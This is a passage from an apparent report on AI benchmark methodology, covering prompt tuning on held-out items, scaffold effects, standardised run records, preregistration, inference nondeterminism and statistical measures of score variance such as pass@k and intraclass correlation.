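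Finally, the evaluator freezes the protocol and runs it on the remaining 20% to 30% of the items, which nobody looked at during tuning. The evaluator reports only this score.

Reporting the score from the tuning items would inflate it, even if no prompt were any better than the others. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving any item whichever prompt it gets, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 items. Chance makes each prompt's score vary around 60%, with a standard deviation of

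√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points.

If the prompts' results are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, or 69%. The evaluator would choose that prompt and report 69%, but the model would score about 60% on new items. In practice, some items are hard whatever the prompt, so the scores are correlated and the inflation is usually smaller, though it still grows with the number of prompts tried.

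Evaluators can also build knowledge of particular items into the set-up. The Decoder described tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built scaffold, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet's ban on scaffolds made for the benchmark is meant to prevent this. ARC-AGI-3 also has 25 public games that developers can use for tuning, while ARC Prize holds back other games for the official score.

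Holding items back makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator sets aside a quarter of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified for final scoring, the reported score comes from only 125 items. For a model that solves about 80% of them, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 on the full set. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and tuning on a very large test doesn't require most of its items.

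If a test doesn't come divided, the Network tells evaluators to divide it themselves and document how they did it. Two organisations could then report scores on different items, which would make their results harder to compare. The test's publisher could avoid this by dividing it once for everyone.

### Fixed grading, flexible generation

The Network requires grading to always be the same but lets prompts and settings vary with the purpose, which makes practical sense. If an evaluator improves a rubric after seeing some early replies, as the Network allows, it can regrade every model's saved replies with fairly little work. If it changes a prompt, it has to run the models again.

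CORE-Bench shows why scores should be compared only when they are graded the same way. After Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Claude Code, the HAL team reviewed its answers by hand. They accepted eight that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected and removed one task that had become impossible because its data had disappeared from the web. This raised the score to 95%. The leaderboard gives a hand-checked figure for that entry only, so the 51% that Opus 4.1 scored in CORE-Agent should be compared with 78%, not 95%. Some of Opus 4.1's rejected answers may also have been right.

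A company that plans to use the same prompt with whichever model it buys should test every candidate with that prompt. An institute that wants to know whether a model could help an attacker should look for the prompt that works best with that model. Differences in prompting between institutes on the reading test SQuAD2.0 show that organisations also need to agree on the prompt when checking whether they can reproduce each other's results.

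The two sides of the rule can overlap. Laboratory B's grading program, for example, rejected any reply without an answer line. The evaluator can use the same grader for every model and adjust each model's prompt until the model reliably writes that line. This removes a difference in formatting without making the grading more lenient for any model.

### The problem of unequal effort

The main objection to adapting tests is that evaluators may put more effort into one model than another, and readers can't see how much effort each model received. In the earlier example, trying 20 prompts on the reported items raised a score from 60% to 69% by luck alone. A developer that did this for its own model but tried only one prompt on a competitor's would report a nine-point lead even if the two models were equally good. Choosing prompts on a separate set of items removes the luck, but the model that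 received more effort may still have a better prompt.

CORE-Bench has the same weakness. Its leaderboard includes several Claude models run with Claude Code, but GPT-5's two scores, 27% and 11%, apparently both came from scaffolds other than Codex. Opus 4.5 scored 78%, and part of its lead over GPT-5 may exist because somebody tried a well-suited scaffold with Claude. The HAL team expects developers to have a lasting advantage over outside evaluators, because developers can train their models to fit their own scaffolds.

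OpenAI's comparison on ARC-AGI-3 was uneven too. The Decoder compared the 38.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the two extra settings to the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5's score came from ARC Prize's official set-up, while Sol's came from the public games, which ARC Prize doesn't use for official scores. A fixed scaffold doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. The Decoder said ARC Prize might have tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered.

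One reply is to give every model an equal elicitation budget, with the same number of configurations tried, the same tuning items, and the same limits on staff time and spending. This would remove the most obvious unfairness, but staff get more from an hour's work when they already know a model well or have its developer's guide. OpenAI's suggestion of a fixed set of scaffolds, chosen in advance, is easier to check. An evaluator who wants to report only each model's best scaffold should choose it using the tuning items, because choosing it on the test items would inflate the score, just as choosing a prompt on them would.

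Giving every model the same testing budget suits comparisons better than safety tests. An institute that has found a promising way to make a model carry out an attack shouldn't stop because it has used up the budget it gave a weaker model.

Evaluators also have to keep to the budgets they announce. ARC Prize's testing policy caps official runs at $10,000 each, but all 12 Astra runs in the table above cost over $17,000. Anyone comparing Astra with a model that ARC Prize held to the limit would need to know that.

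The other reply is to publish a standard score and an adapted score side by side, as ARC Prize now does. It uses the standard score to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted score to show how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

Each score can show something the other doesn't. With the adapted scaffold, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2%, so the test barely separated them. The standard scaffold separated them more clearly, with scores of 70.3% and 54.9%. But someone who saw only the standard scores would conclude that both models were still far from mastering these games, even though a general setting available to any customer brought them close to the maximum.

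Publishing both scores doesn't ensure that readers see both. ARC Prize released both sets of figures for the first Astra on the day the model launched. OpenAI nevertheless used the 99.9% from the adapted scaffold to declare the era of artificial general intelligence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Even ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, although the first comes from the standard scaffold and the second from the adapted one. Comparing the two gives a gain of 92 points in two months, but the gain on the standard scaffold was 55 points.

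## The case for a common record of every run

Supporters of the third view expect developers, institutes and auditors to keep testing in different ways, because these organisations test for different reasons. They would therefore standardise the record of what each organisation ran, and would label every published result with details such as the scaffold used. ARC Prize's results page, for example, would mislead fewer readers if it named the scaffold that produced each score.

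A benchmark score can mislead if it is reported without naming the software that produced it. In 2023, one source reported a score of 63.7 for Meta's language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Another reported 48.8. Batzner and colleagues attribute the gap to different evaluation software. Anyone who compared the lower score with a rival model's score from the software that produced the higher one would have put LLaMA about 15 points too far behind.

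### What a record contains

Batzner and colleagues propose Every Eval Ever, a common format for evaluation results with a public database to hold them. It does not run tests. Each record describes one run of one model in machine-readable text. It lists the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the settings, and the scores with their metrics. An optional second file holds the data for each test item.

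The format's designers consulted about 150 researchers. They included a field only if somebody already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it to interpret or reuse a score, and others could be expected to supply it in future.

The table shows part of a record for an invented run in which laboratory B tested model M on 100 algebra questions. It uses the format's field names, with the values in readable form.

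| Field | Entry | Wrong comparison it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `source_type` | Evaluation run | Counting a figure copied from a paper as a second, separate test |
| `evaluator_relationship` | Third party | Taking a developer's score for its own model as independent confirmation |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | 3 March 2026 | Treating an old result that someone uploaded last week as a new one |
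| `eval_library` | Inspect, with version | Comparing scores from different software, as with LLaMA |
| `model_info` | Model M, February version | Mixing up two versions sold under one name |
| `inference_platform` | Name of the host | Blaming the model for a host's faulty copy |
| `temperature`, `max_tokens` | 0; 2,000 | Comparing full replies with replies cut off early |
| `source_data` | Location of the algebra test | Comparing scores from two tests with similar names |
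| `metric_config` | Accuracy, higher is better | Ranking models in the wrong order on a measure where low scores are good |
| `llm_scoring` | Grading model and its prompt | Comparing a strict grader's scores with a lenient one's |
| `score_details` | 0.58, standard error 0.049 | Reading a two-point gap on 100 items as a real difference |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | Link to the item file | Comparing totals when the two runs used different items |

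The item file would also show why laboratories A and B got different scores for model M. A reader can't tell from the totals alone why one is 71 and the other 58. The item file can keep every reply, the answer that the program extracted and the extraction method. A reader could find the replies in which M gave the right fare but left out the answer line, then rescore B's saved replies by A's rule without running the model again.

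The definition of the metric matters even when two sources use the same word for it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better:

perplexity = e^(total loss / number of units)

Some programs calculate perplexity per token and others per word. For Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word from the same loss. Researchers often use perplexity to check how much compression has degraded a model. A compressed copy with a token perplexity of 6 would be worse than the original, but would look better if compared with the original's word perplexity of 8.79.

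The database gives every run its own identifier, so it can keep both LLaMA scores and show where each came from. It does not indicate which of two conflicting results is right.

### What the collected results leave out

By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results came from 31 sources and programs, each with its own format. Many of the fields in the table above were usually empty.

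| Field | Average share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or repository of the source | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Sample size behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Output limit | 23% |

These averages give each of the 31 formats equal weight, however many results it supplied, which makes the records look more complete than they are. Across all results, the platform is unknown or missing in 98% of cases. The difference probably arises because one source, the research-paper site alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the results, and papers seldom name the platform.

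Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on top of this database to turn its raw fields into warnings for readers. Their reproducibility signal flags results that lack the information somebody else would need to rerun the test. The required fields are the temperature and output limit and, for tests of agents, also the software, the plan of the run and its limits. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. Every result from an agent test lacked both the plan and the limits.

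The check is only a rough signal. Some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature, so a blank temperature field isn't always an omission. A run can also pass the check even if nobody knows its random seed or the hardware it ran on.

The comparability signal compares reports of the same model on the same metric. If the scores differ by more than 5%, it flags them and lists the settings that differ. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported a score, 94 exceeded that threshold. But the threshold is the same for every test and doesn't account for chance. If two organisations each drew 100 items from a large pool, and the model could solve 60% of the pool, their scores would differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time even if their procedures were identical. On a test with 10,000 items, a 3-point gap could be real, but the signal would not flag it.

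Two further signals show who reported a score and how much of the benchmark's documentation exists. The cards also trace each score to the exact part of the test it came from. For example, GPT-5's 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Another "MATH" score may cover different questions.

Policymakers told the researchers they had little time to piece together technical details, so the cards have a plain-language mode. In that mode, if a prompt setting is missing, readers see a sentence explaining that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model.

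### Registering the plan before the run

Even a complete record describes only the runs that somebody chose to publish. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on ten tests. Its model will come out ahead on about five by chance. If the developer publishes only those five, with every field filled in, each record will be accurate, but readers will wrongly think its model is better.

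Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Medicine adopted it after drug companies buried unfavourable trials, and psychology after many of its published findings failed to replicate. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts it to AI in a six-phase procedure.

A school might want to know whether model M can tutor algebra. In the first phase, its evaluators write down that purpose and what would count as success. In the second, they choose the test, scoring rule and analysis, and give their reasons. In the third, they draw up a project plan and submit everything so far to a repository that date-stamps it.

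They collect data only after this, in the fourth phase. If a pilot run shows that M often leaves out the answer line, they can change the extraction rule and note the change. They analyse the results in the fifth phase, and in the sixth they publish a report that explains every departure from the registered plan. A reader can then see that M scored 71 under the new rule but would have scored 58 under the original one, and judge whether the change was fair.

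The procedure lets evaluators change their minds, which should make it easier to adopt. It also lets them keep the registration private or show it only to a review board, which may be necessary for tests of dangerous abilities. A private plan is much less useful to outside readers, because they can't tell whether the evaluator registered other plans and dropped them. An evaluator could also run the test first and register the "plan" afterwards. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes that the evaluator can't make to a finished experiment.

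They also argue that forms completed after a test can make questionable practices look respectable. That is a fair criticism of the common record on its own, but the record could easily link to the registered plan. Evaluation Cards has a field for such a link, though it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

Preregistration matters particularly in safety tests that look for rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that, before anyone decides whether to release the model, evaluators register the kinds of harm they will look for, the failure rate they want to be able to detect, their sampling method and their decision criteria. The detectable rate determines the size of the test. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one. After 300 attempts with no harmful reply,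 the evaluator can rule out only rates above roughly 1%. Without a registered target, an evaluator could easily stop at 300 and call the model safe.

### What evaluators should tell their readers

A machine-readable record is of limited use to a minister or a hospital manager. *What information should AI evaluators share?* by Canada's industry department, ISED, proposes a minimum that every evaluator should disclose. Evaluators should state the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations of the results, and any conflicts of interest. If a language model did the grading, they should give its version and prompt and say how far people checked its work.

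The first of these has no close equivalent among the main fields of Every Eval Ever. A score for a typical user who asks once doesn't measure how the model responds to an attacker who asks the same thing in hundreds of different ways, even if both tests used the same items and settings.

ISED wants openness to be the default but would vary the level of detail by audience. The public would get enough to understand a result. Trusted bodies, such as other governments' institutes, could see more under controls, and the developer might receive the full list of weaknesses. Some material, such as dangerous questions and methods of attack, would stay out of public reports.

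The record of a run should describe an auditor's conflicts of interest in more detail than "first party" or "third party", because an auditor can be a separate company and still depend on the developer for its income, or see only what the developer chooses to show it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes reporting who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the evaluation reports in its analysis left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access.

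An initiative called Evals-consensus is trying to decide which of the many proposed practices are essential. It uses the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions in rounds and members can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the initiative preregistered its protocol and is seeking views from people in governance, policy, academia and industry, and from practising evaluators. The panel can establish which practices these people would accept, but experiments are needed to test whether those practices bring two laboratories' scores closer together.

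### Unlike runs, blank fields and unused forms

Supporters of a fixed procedure think a record comes too late. A reader can learn from it that one model had a planning tool and another did not, but still won't know what the second model would have scored with the tool.

Some differences between organisations' runs can be corrected without running the evaluation again. OpenAI and Anthropic used different sets of items for SWE-bench Verified, but if both published their results for each item, anyone could recalculate the two scores on the items they shared. Differences in grading can also be corrected if the models' replies were saved, because the replies can be graded again by the same method. Differences in prompts, tools, reasoning effort or budget require new runs.

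Records don't always show why results differ. When Batzner and colleagues compared their reruns of public tests with the official results, the common format exposed mismatches, but missing details about the host left some of the causes uncertain.

A second complaint is that developers won't fill in the form. Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairs of model and benchmark with reports from both the developer and an outside party. On average, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to rerun the test, and the developers had filled in none. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, found that companies rely heavily on internal safety evaluations and rarely share them. A public format can't do much about results that companies keep private.

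Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records, because requiring every field would exclude most existing results. It shows unknown settings as unknown instead of filling in a default. This is a sensible way to begin, but a developer loses little by leaving a field blank. Evaluation Cards shows readers the gaps and deliberately gives no grades or pass marks. A regulator or a large buyer could go further and refuse to consider scores without certain fields. ISED worries that overly rigid approaches would encourage gaming. A developer could, for example, fill in every field and still choose the most flattering runs.

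Earlier forms have also gone largely unused. Reuel and colleagues attribute this to evaluators having to copy information by hand that they had already put in other documents. Every Eval Ever addresses this with software that converts existing logs. Its converter for Inspect extracts the software version, the time of the run, the scores, the tools and limits, and the grading model with its prompt where the log includes them. Other converters read logs from HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness, two widely used evaluation programs, and contributors have written more for public leaderboards.

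Automatic conversion is the strongest part of the case because evaluators have to do almost nothing, but it can introduce errors. When an item in a log from the LM Evaluation Harness has no numerical score, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer incorrect. Anyone who recalculated an average from those items would count a missing score as a failure by the model. The database checks new records for required fields and correct data types, but those checks wouldn't catch this error.

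Sharing records can also save money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in the database would cost between about $220,000 and $370,000 at the prices of mid-range and expensive models. They assume short questions and leave out the extra cost of agents, repeated runs and human grading, so the true figure would be far higher. A small institute that can reuse well-documented results can spend its money on new tests instead.

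### Where the three views agree and where they part

The three views overlap more than their supporters' arguments suggest. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* summarises guidance that includes all three, recommending a clear and repeatable process, prompts and settings adjusted to measure each model fairly, and a record of the model, settings, prompts and scoring.

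All of them need a common record of every run, because without one nobody can check whether a laboratory followed a fixed procedure or how much effort an evaluator put into adapting a test. They can also agree that an evaluator should decide what a test is for before choosing its set-up, and that scores meant for comparison need to be graded the same way.

Much of the remaining disagreement about whether to fix the procedure or adapt it is factual. If a change of prompt or scaffold moved every model's score by about the same amount, a fixed procedure would rank models correctly, and adapting it would waste money when the aim is to compare them. But if such changes often reverse the ranking, a single procedure can put the wrong model first. Changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of two Claude models on CORE-Bench, but one small example can't establish how common such reversals are.

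Supporters of a fixed procedure also assume that two laboratories following the same written protocol will get nearly the same score. If hosts, software and chance still make their scores differ, the laboratories will need to identify those causes before a stricter protocol helps much. Supporters of adaptation have to show that different evaluators are about equally good at finding a model's best performance, because otherwise the scores will partly measure the evaluator's skill.

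For a common record to work, developers would have to supply the settings they now leave out, and readers would have to check those settings before comparing two results.

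## How much a score varies by chance

Two laboratories can follow the same protocol exactly and still report different scores, because a model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anyone attributing the difference to the models, the hosts or the procedure first needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### Why a score moves when nothing has changed

Some of the variation is deliberate, because any temperature above zero adds randomness to the choice of tokens. Replies to the same prompt can still differ at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round off after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A host processes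 many customers' requests together, and the number in the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. That number depends on how busy the host is, which the evaluator can't control. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

The company asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company rewrote the code to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fastest version of that code took 42 seconds on a speed test that normally took 26. An evaluator who runs an open model on their own machines could use the slower code, but one who tests a closed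 model through its developer's servers could not.

A small difference in wording rarely matters in a short answer, but it matters more for an agent, which reads its own earlier output at every step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the same agent to repair the web framework Django, both at temperature zero. The agent's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. It then planned to "search for" a piece of code in the first attempt and to "check" the source code in the second. In the first attempt, the agent looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

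### Sixty thousand attempts at the same 500 items

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect of such differences on SWE-bench Verified scores. They tested three open models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, at both its recommended temperature and zero. That made 12 set-ups, and they ran all 500 items ten times in each, for 60,000 attempts. The table shows the average score in each set-up and the standard deviation between its ten runs.

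| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

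The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the set-up. An evaluator who ran the test once could have reported any score between the best and the worst. That gap grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation (median 1.5 points) is a better guide to what one more run would give.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread in any set-up. It delayed the point at which two attempts first differed, but that point was still very early for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, where the median moved from the 5th token to the 56th. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, so an evaluator who chose it for stability would have understated the model's performance.

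The scaffold still affected scores much more than chance did. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, a gap too large to be due to chance.

The study also gives a formula for how many runs an evaluator needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two agents, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each agent needs about

runs = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

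where s is the standard deviation between runs. With s at 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent and a one-point difference takes 36. At that spread, the five runs that Anthropic averaged for Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably detect only gaps of about 2.7 points.

These figures may not carry over to the best current models. If a model solves nearly every item, its score has less room to vary. But the researchers expect scores to vary more on longer tasks, because early differences have more steps in which to grow, though they didn't test this.

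### Variation between items and between runs

Repeating a test shows how much the score varies on a fixed set of items. A different set of equally suitable items would have given a different score too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. Suppose a model has some fixed chance of solving each item. The between-item variance measures how much that chance differs from item to item, and the within-item variance measures how much the result varies when the model repeats the same item. For an average over n items with k runs each,

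variance of the score = between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (n × k)

The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is the square root of this.

Suppose a model takes a 500-item test with a between-item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.10. If answers are marked right or wrong, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average score, so this model scores 50%. With one run, the variance of the score is 0.25/500 and the standard error is 2.2 points. Five runs reduce the standard error only to 1.8 points, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 1.7, because repeating the same items gives no information about other items.

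If two organisations test the same model on the same 500 items, both scores reflect the same mix of easy and hard items, so the between-item variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference still includes the within-item variation from both organisations' scores.

| Quantity | Standard error, one run | Standard error, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Score, as an estimate for items of this kind | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
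| Score, as an estimate for these 500 items | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Gap between two organisations using the same items | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Gap between two organisations using different items | 3.2 points | 2.6 points |

If both organisations follow the same procedure and run the same items once, their scores will be within about 3.9 points of each other 95% of the time. With five runs each, that range narrows to 1.8 points. A three-point gap could therefore easily be due to chance after one run, but after five it would suggest a real difference in procedure. If the organisations drew different items, even five runs each wouldn't show whether the gap came from procedure, which is a good reason to publish the identifiers of the items in use.

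A common mistake is to treat 500 items with five runs each as 2,500 independent results. In this example, that gives a standard error of 1.0 point, which is too small for a claim about items of this kind and too large for a claim about these 500. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same problem in real data from 16 models, each run five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. For most of these models, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

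The correct intervals are wide enough to make much of the order in a typical ranking uncertain. Zhou and colleagues could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard. *evalci* (2026), which presents a small program for calculating such intervals, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours in another public comparison were not statistically significant.

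Comparing two models item by item reduces the variance of the difference between their scores, because models usually agree to some extent on which items are hard. The agreement is only partial, so the between-item part of the variance doesn't cancel fully. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores on each item have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by a third. The method needs no extra testing, but it does need both models' results for each item, which most published records leave out.

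Miller also explains why lowering the temperature can make a score less precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering true-or-false questions correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always correctly answers the questions where its chance was above one half, and always fails those where it was below. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance, which more runs can't reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

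### These items, or items like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) names the two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the items that could have been in the test. The best estimates of the two are often nearly equal, but their uncertainty differs.

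Two laboratories checking whether they can reproduce each other's results need benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on a fixed set of items. A government that wants to know whether a model can help with cyberattacks needs generalized accuracy, which also covers similar items outside that set, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the test. One model can be clearly better than another on the fixed items even when the evidence doesn't show which is better on similar ones.

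To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields. In its simplest form, it assumes that

log-odds of a right answer = the model's ability − the item's difficulty

and that the difficulties follow a bell curve. The evaluator fits the abilities and the spread of difficulties to all the results together, then works out how each model would do on new items from the same curve.

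The researchers tried this method on 22 leading language models and three tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, shows that on GPQA-Diamond the method gave about the same scores as simple averages but with narrower intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gave intervals that were much too wide because it treated differences between questions as noise.

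The method also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions the models would get wrong. In BIG-Bench Hard, some of the models scored about 83% on both a task about reading tables and a task about judging logical arguments, but their patterns of failure differed. Their results on each table question varied less from run to run than their results on each logic question.

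The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions and may be wrong if the distribution of item difficulties is far from a bell curve, although the method provides some ways to check this. Any estimate of generalized accuracy also assumes that the items are a fair sample of some larger set, which is seldom quite true. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the most recent public problems on a programming site and acknowledge that these were not a random sample.

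### Averages, best attempts and votes

The right way to combine several runs depends on how the system will be used. The average suits someone who will make a single attempt. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it suits someone who can check the answers and keep the right one, as an attacker often can. Pass^k estimates how often all k attempts succeed, which matters to a company that will let an agent issue refunds without supervision. A majority vote takes the most common answer, and suits a user who is willing to pay for several attempts but can't tell which is right.

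Two hypothetical agents show how much these can differ. The steady agent always solves the same 60 of 100 items and fails the other 40. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any item on each attempt. The figures are for five attempts, and those for the vote assume that each item has only two possible answers.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60% | 60% |
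| At least one success (pass@5) | 60% | 99% |
| Majority vote | 60% | 68% |
| All five succeed (pass^5) | 60% | 8% |

Real agents fall in between. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent averaged 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Comparing DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 with Devstral-2's average would make the gap between them look like 11 percentage points instead of 29.

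A larger k gives a higher pass@k score, so an evaluator can't compare pass@5 with pass@10. To estimate pass@5 from ten runs, the evaluator calculates the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain at least one success. If the model succeeded on an item in four of the ten runs, 6 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate for that item is 97.6%.

### Measuring consistency separately

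The Princeton researchers who urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement also think consistency deserves its own score. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five and refuses it on the other two. The airline could treat identical customers differently, which an average wouldn't show.

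Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task gets 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. The steady agent would score 1, and the erratic agent would score 0.04 over a very large number of runs.

The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newer ones did not reliably improve on both tests. The researchers also scored robustness to faults and rewording, and how well agents could predict their own failures. When these scores were combined with consistency, reliability had improved only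 slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had risen a great deal.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. Part of the explanation may also be that a weak model gets full marks for consistency on a task it fails every time. Consistency scores are comparable only when they come from the same number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would average about 0.2 with five runs and 0.1 with ten.

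One objection is that improving accuracy will also make agents consistent, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. The researchers accept this but note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, since someone who asks for ideas several times probably wants different ones. The researchers agree, and would let evaluators drop the measure where variety is useful. They used only two tests, with one scaffold each, so they can't tell how much of the inconsistency comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds.

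Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose a different measure, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items:

ICC = between-item variance / (between-item variance + within-item variance)

The 500-item example above has an ICC of 0.6, which falls between poor (less than 0.5) and good (0.75 or more) by the convention the researchers use. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on every question in GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty. They did the same with 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine information from several documents. The within-item figures in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

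| Test | Model | Accuracy | Between-item variance | Within-item variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
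| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

At level 3, GPT-5's results on a given question varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's, with a within-item variance of 0.09 compared with 0.04. Its ICC was still twice GPT-4o's, which Mustahsan and colleagues read as a large gain in consistency. GPT-4o's ICC is low mainly because it failed nearly all the questions, so its scores differed little from one question to another. Evaluators who want to know how erratic an agent is therefore need the within-item variance as well as the ICC.

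For the same reason, it is hard to accept the researchers' rule that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate but had a lower ICC. Whether that gain is real depends on its standard error. Princeton University's advice to NIST is safer. It recommends reporting the variance across runs for each task, from which readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

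### Dividing a budget between items and runs

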